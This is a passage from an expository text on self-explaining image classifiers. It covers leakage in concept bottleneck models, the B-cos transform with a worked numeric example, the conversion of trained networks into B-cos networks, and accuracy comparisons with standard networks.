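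Joint training is most prone to leakage when there is only one concept, so the effect is probably smaller with a full list. The result also depends on $\lambda$. The paper contradicts itself about which version responds best to corrected concepts, so it doesn't establish how much leakage harms interventions.

The researchers also made saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs with all three methods they tried. They admit that the maps may be at fault, which is reasonable given how such maps perform in other tests. The concept labels could also explain the result, because every photograph of a species had the same attributes, even when the legs were out of view. The easiest way to predict leg colour may be to recognise the species from its head. The concept unit would then be accurate without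 depending on the legs, like the "aeroplane" axis in concept whitening that responded to blue backgrounds.

Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only version that works as intended. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to repair the bottleneck itself. They observe that training a unit to predict a concept doesn't stop it from encoding other things, so they add a penalty on any information in the unit beyond its concept. In the example of the two yellow birds, the penalty would favour the same output for both. This should make interventions more trustworthy, but a network without leakage can only separate classes that the listed concepts separate, so it couldn't tell goldfinches from warblers if no concept distinguished them.

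Another obstacle is the need for concept labels, which *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) counts among the design's main limitations. The survey also describes using CLIP to convert each concept word into a vector that replaces human annotation. This saves a great deal of work, but mistakes in CLIP's associations can then end up in the concepts, as they can when CLIP supplies region masks.

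### The B-cos transform

Neither prototypes nor concepts say precisely how much each pixel contributed to the label. B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022 and extended to vision transformers in 2024, were designed to do this. For an input $x$ and weights $w$, a B-cos unit has no bias and computes

$$f(x) = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^T x, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

where $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With $B = 1$ the first factor vanishes and the unit is an ordinary linear one. With $B = 2$ the output shrinks when the match is poor. For an input of length 1 at a cosine of 0.5, the output is 0.5 with $B = 1$ and 0.25 with $B = 2$. At a cosine of 0.1 it is 0.1 and 0.01, and at a cosine of 1 it is 1 in both cases.

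A unit with a higher $B$ can therefore give a large output only if its weights closely resemble its input. Training rewards a high logit for the right class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in pictures of that class.

The unit is not linear, because the cosine changes with the input. But for one particular photograph every cosine is just a number, so every layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, write out the consequence for a network of $L$ layers. If $a_l$ is the input to layer $l$, then

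$$f(x) = W_L(a_L)\cdots W_2(a_2)\,W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

For an input $x$, the whole network reduces to one matrix $W(x)$. Multiplying each weight in a class's row by its pixel value gives that pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up to the class's logit.

Take two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.8, and $B = 2$. The first layer has two units, with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their cosines with the input are 0.6 and 0.8, so their outputs are $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ and $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The second layer has one unit with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its cosine with $(0.36, 0.64)$ is 0.991, and its output is 0.722. Multiplying the matrices gives

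$$W(x) = 0.991 \times (0.6,\ 0.8)\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} \approx (0.357,\ 0.635)$$

The contributions are $0.357 \times 0.6 = 0.214$ and $0.635 \times 0.8 = 0.508$, which add up to 0.722. A program can get the same result from one backward pass if it treats the cosine factors as constants.

### What an exact summary leaves out

The collapse is an identity, so a faithfulness test would find no approximation error. But it accounts only for the output on one photograph, not for how the output would change if the photograph did. The first unit in the example has weights $(1,0)$, so the second pixel contributes exactly 0 to its output of 0.36. Yet setting the second pixel to 0 raises the cosine from 0.6 to 1 and the output to 0.6. The second pixel was lowering the output, which the summary doesn't show, so a contribution of 0 doesn't mean that a pixel has no effect.

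Like a B-cos network, a ReLU network without biases is linear for any one photograph, so its input gradient multiplied by the pixel values adds up exactly to the logit. The resulting maps are usually hard to read. If B-cos maps are clearer, this is because training has aligned the weights with the input.

In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) retrained a ResNet-18 without biases at several values of $B$ and scored its maps with the same kind of grid test that Gairola and colleagues used. Each grid had nine photographs, so an evenly spread map would score 11%. The maps scored 33.8% with $B = 1$, 84.2% with $B = 1.5$ and 87.4% with $B = 2$. The linear summary exists at every setting, but only the higher values of $B$ produced well-placed maps.

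Anything that adds a constant inside the network makes the summary incomplete. Ordinary batch normalisation does this by subtracting an average. When Arya and colleagues used it instead of a version without that subtraction, the ResNet-18's grid score fell from 86.8% to 28.8%, while accuracy fell by only half a point. Vision transformers also add information about each patch's position, which acts like a bias. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* that earlier work found good explanations despite this, but the summary is not quite exact for those networks.

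B-cos networks encode each pixel as six numbers, $(r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b)$, instead of three. With three numbers, dark grey $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and light grey $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$ point in the same direction, so a cosine can't distinguish them, and a black pixel contributes nothing. Using six numbers solves both problems and also lets the program draw $W(x)$ in colour, so a map can look like a cut-out of the object.

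Such a picture is attractive, but neither the exact arithmetic nor a high grid score proves that people understand the network. Testing that would require an experiment in which people use the pictures to predict the network's next answer or find a fault in it.

### Converting a trained network

Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so Arya and colleagues worked out how to convert an existing one:

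1. Let the first layer accept six numbers per pixel. Each old weight $w$ becomes $w/2$ for the original channel and $-w/2$ for the inverted one. After the usual normalisation the inverted channel is the negative of the original, so the result is the same as before.
2. Keep the ReLUs and the lengths of the weights. For a given photograph a ReLU multiplies by 1 or 0, so it fits into the linear summary. The network still gives the same outputs, and one can now regard it as a B-cos network with $B = 1$ and biases.
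3. Set $B$ to 2 and all biases to zero. This damages the predictions.
4. Fine-tune the network until it recovers, for up to 90 passes through the training photographs.

They also tried raising $B$ and shrinking the biases gradually, but the abrupt change worked about as well and was simpler.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy for some of the twelve networks they converted. The second column matters because conversion includes 90 passes of extra training, which might improve an ordinary network too.

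| Network | Original | Original with the same extra training | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, first release | 76.1% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, second release | 80.9% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 72.1% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

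Arya and colleagues emphasise that converted networks often beat the originals, as five of the twelve did. With equal training, however, the ordinary network was more accurate in ten of the twelve cases, usually by less than a point and at most by 2.8. The second release of ResNet-50 had originally been trained with a longer and more elaborate procedure, and 90 passes of the simpler one lowered its accuracy by over three points, with or without conversion. Someone who wants to convert a very well-trained network may therefore need to repeat the original procedure.

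The converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate on average than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and reached the same accuracy about five times as fast. The second ResNet-50 needed 10 passes through the training data instead of 90, but the two largest transformers with convolutional first layers never matched the accuracy of the versions trained from scratch. The speedup excludes the time spent training the original network, which is fair if that network already exists.

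The maps improved far more than the accuracy changed. On the grids, the ResNet-18's summary rose from 21.4% before conversion to 87.6% after, about the same as a B-cos network trained from scratch. Across all twelve networks, the gain was between 32.7 and 71.0 points. A plain gradient-based summary is a weak baseline, but on the two networks where the researchers compared other methods, the converted networks' maps also did better than Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on the originals.

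They also converted the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and trained the converted network, without labels, to give each photograph nearly the same description vector as the original network did. They then tested it on classes it had never been trained to name, by matching photographs with phrases.

| Test | Original CLIP | Converted with ImageNet photographs | Converted with captioned web photographs |
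|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60% | 59% | 52% |
| Pets | 86% | 83% | 80% |
| Car models | 54% | 37% | 35% |
| Handwritten digits | 58% | 38% | 38% |

Arya and colleagues call the converted CLIP competitive with the original. This is true for familiar kinds of photograph, such as ImageNet images and pets, but generous for cars and digits, where it performs much worse. The conversion used far fewer images than CLIP's original training, so more data might narrow the gap.

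A converted CLIP can show which pixels make a photograph match a phrase such as "a photo of a cow". On photographs with several objects, its maps located the named object better than Grad-CAM did on the original CLIP. CLIP's last layer uses its own weights to average the features from different positions, and a map of that average was rather diffuse. The sharpest maps came from giving more weight to the features that best matched the phrase. However, those maps exactly explain a different score from the one CLIP uses to match the photograph with the phrase, so they lose part of the guarantee that made B-cos attractive.

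### Accuracy beside standard networks

Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks have both been tested on the collection of 200 bird species. These are the accuracies that Chen and colleagues and Koh and colleagues report for their own designs and for standard networks with the same base:

| Design | Base network | Standard | Self-explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
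| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | Inception-v3 | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Concept bottleneck, independent | Inception-v3 | 82.5% | 76.0% |

Accuracy drops by a few points in most cases, and most for the independent bottleneck, which leaks least. One can't rank the two designs from this table, because the base networks differ and Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird. On full photographs their single networks reached only 72.7% to 75.7%. Adding the logits of three networks raised this to 80.8%, but a viewer then has thirty prototypes per species to consider.

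The concept bottleneck also has an advantage not shown in the table, since it learns from 112 extra labels per photograph. When Koh and colleagues gave a standard network the same labels as a side task, its accuracy rose to 83.8%, so the bottleneck itself lowers accuracy by 3.7 points rather than 2.4. On the knee X-rays, the joint model's error was 0.418, lower than both the standard network's 0.441 and the 0.425 of the network with the side task. This fits the idea that a bottleneck loses little accuracy when the concepts cover the task well.

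More recent work still reports some loss of performance. Groß and colleagues built B-cos versions of graph networks, which process linked points such as the atoms of a molecule, and report slightly lower accuracy in exchange for better explanations. B-cos layers noticeably lowered the quality of the pictures from Bernold and colleagues' image generator. Both applications are quite different from image classification, where the converted networks of Arya and colleagues suggest a smaller loss. The 2025 papers on concept bottlenecks focus more on leakage and interventions than on closing the accuracy gap.

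Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, combine two of the designs. They train a B-cos network, use it to make a first guess at the class, and pick the few features most informative about that class. For each feature, they find the training images with the closest values, and they predict the class by a vote over those images' labels. The linear summary shows which pixels produced the feature in both the input and the matching training image, which is more precise than ProtoPNet's rectangles. They report a score 48.82% higher than the best competing method's on a version of the insertion test for ImageNet. They also call the method competitive with other inherently interpretable networks, which is a weaker claim than matching standard networks.

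The combination shows where a match comes from. It doesn't answer Hoffmann and colleagues' objection, because two patches can have the same feature value for a reason no viewer can see. If the images in half the training classes were JPEG-compressed, COMiX might also find matching heads without showing that compression made them match.
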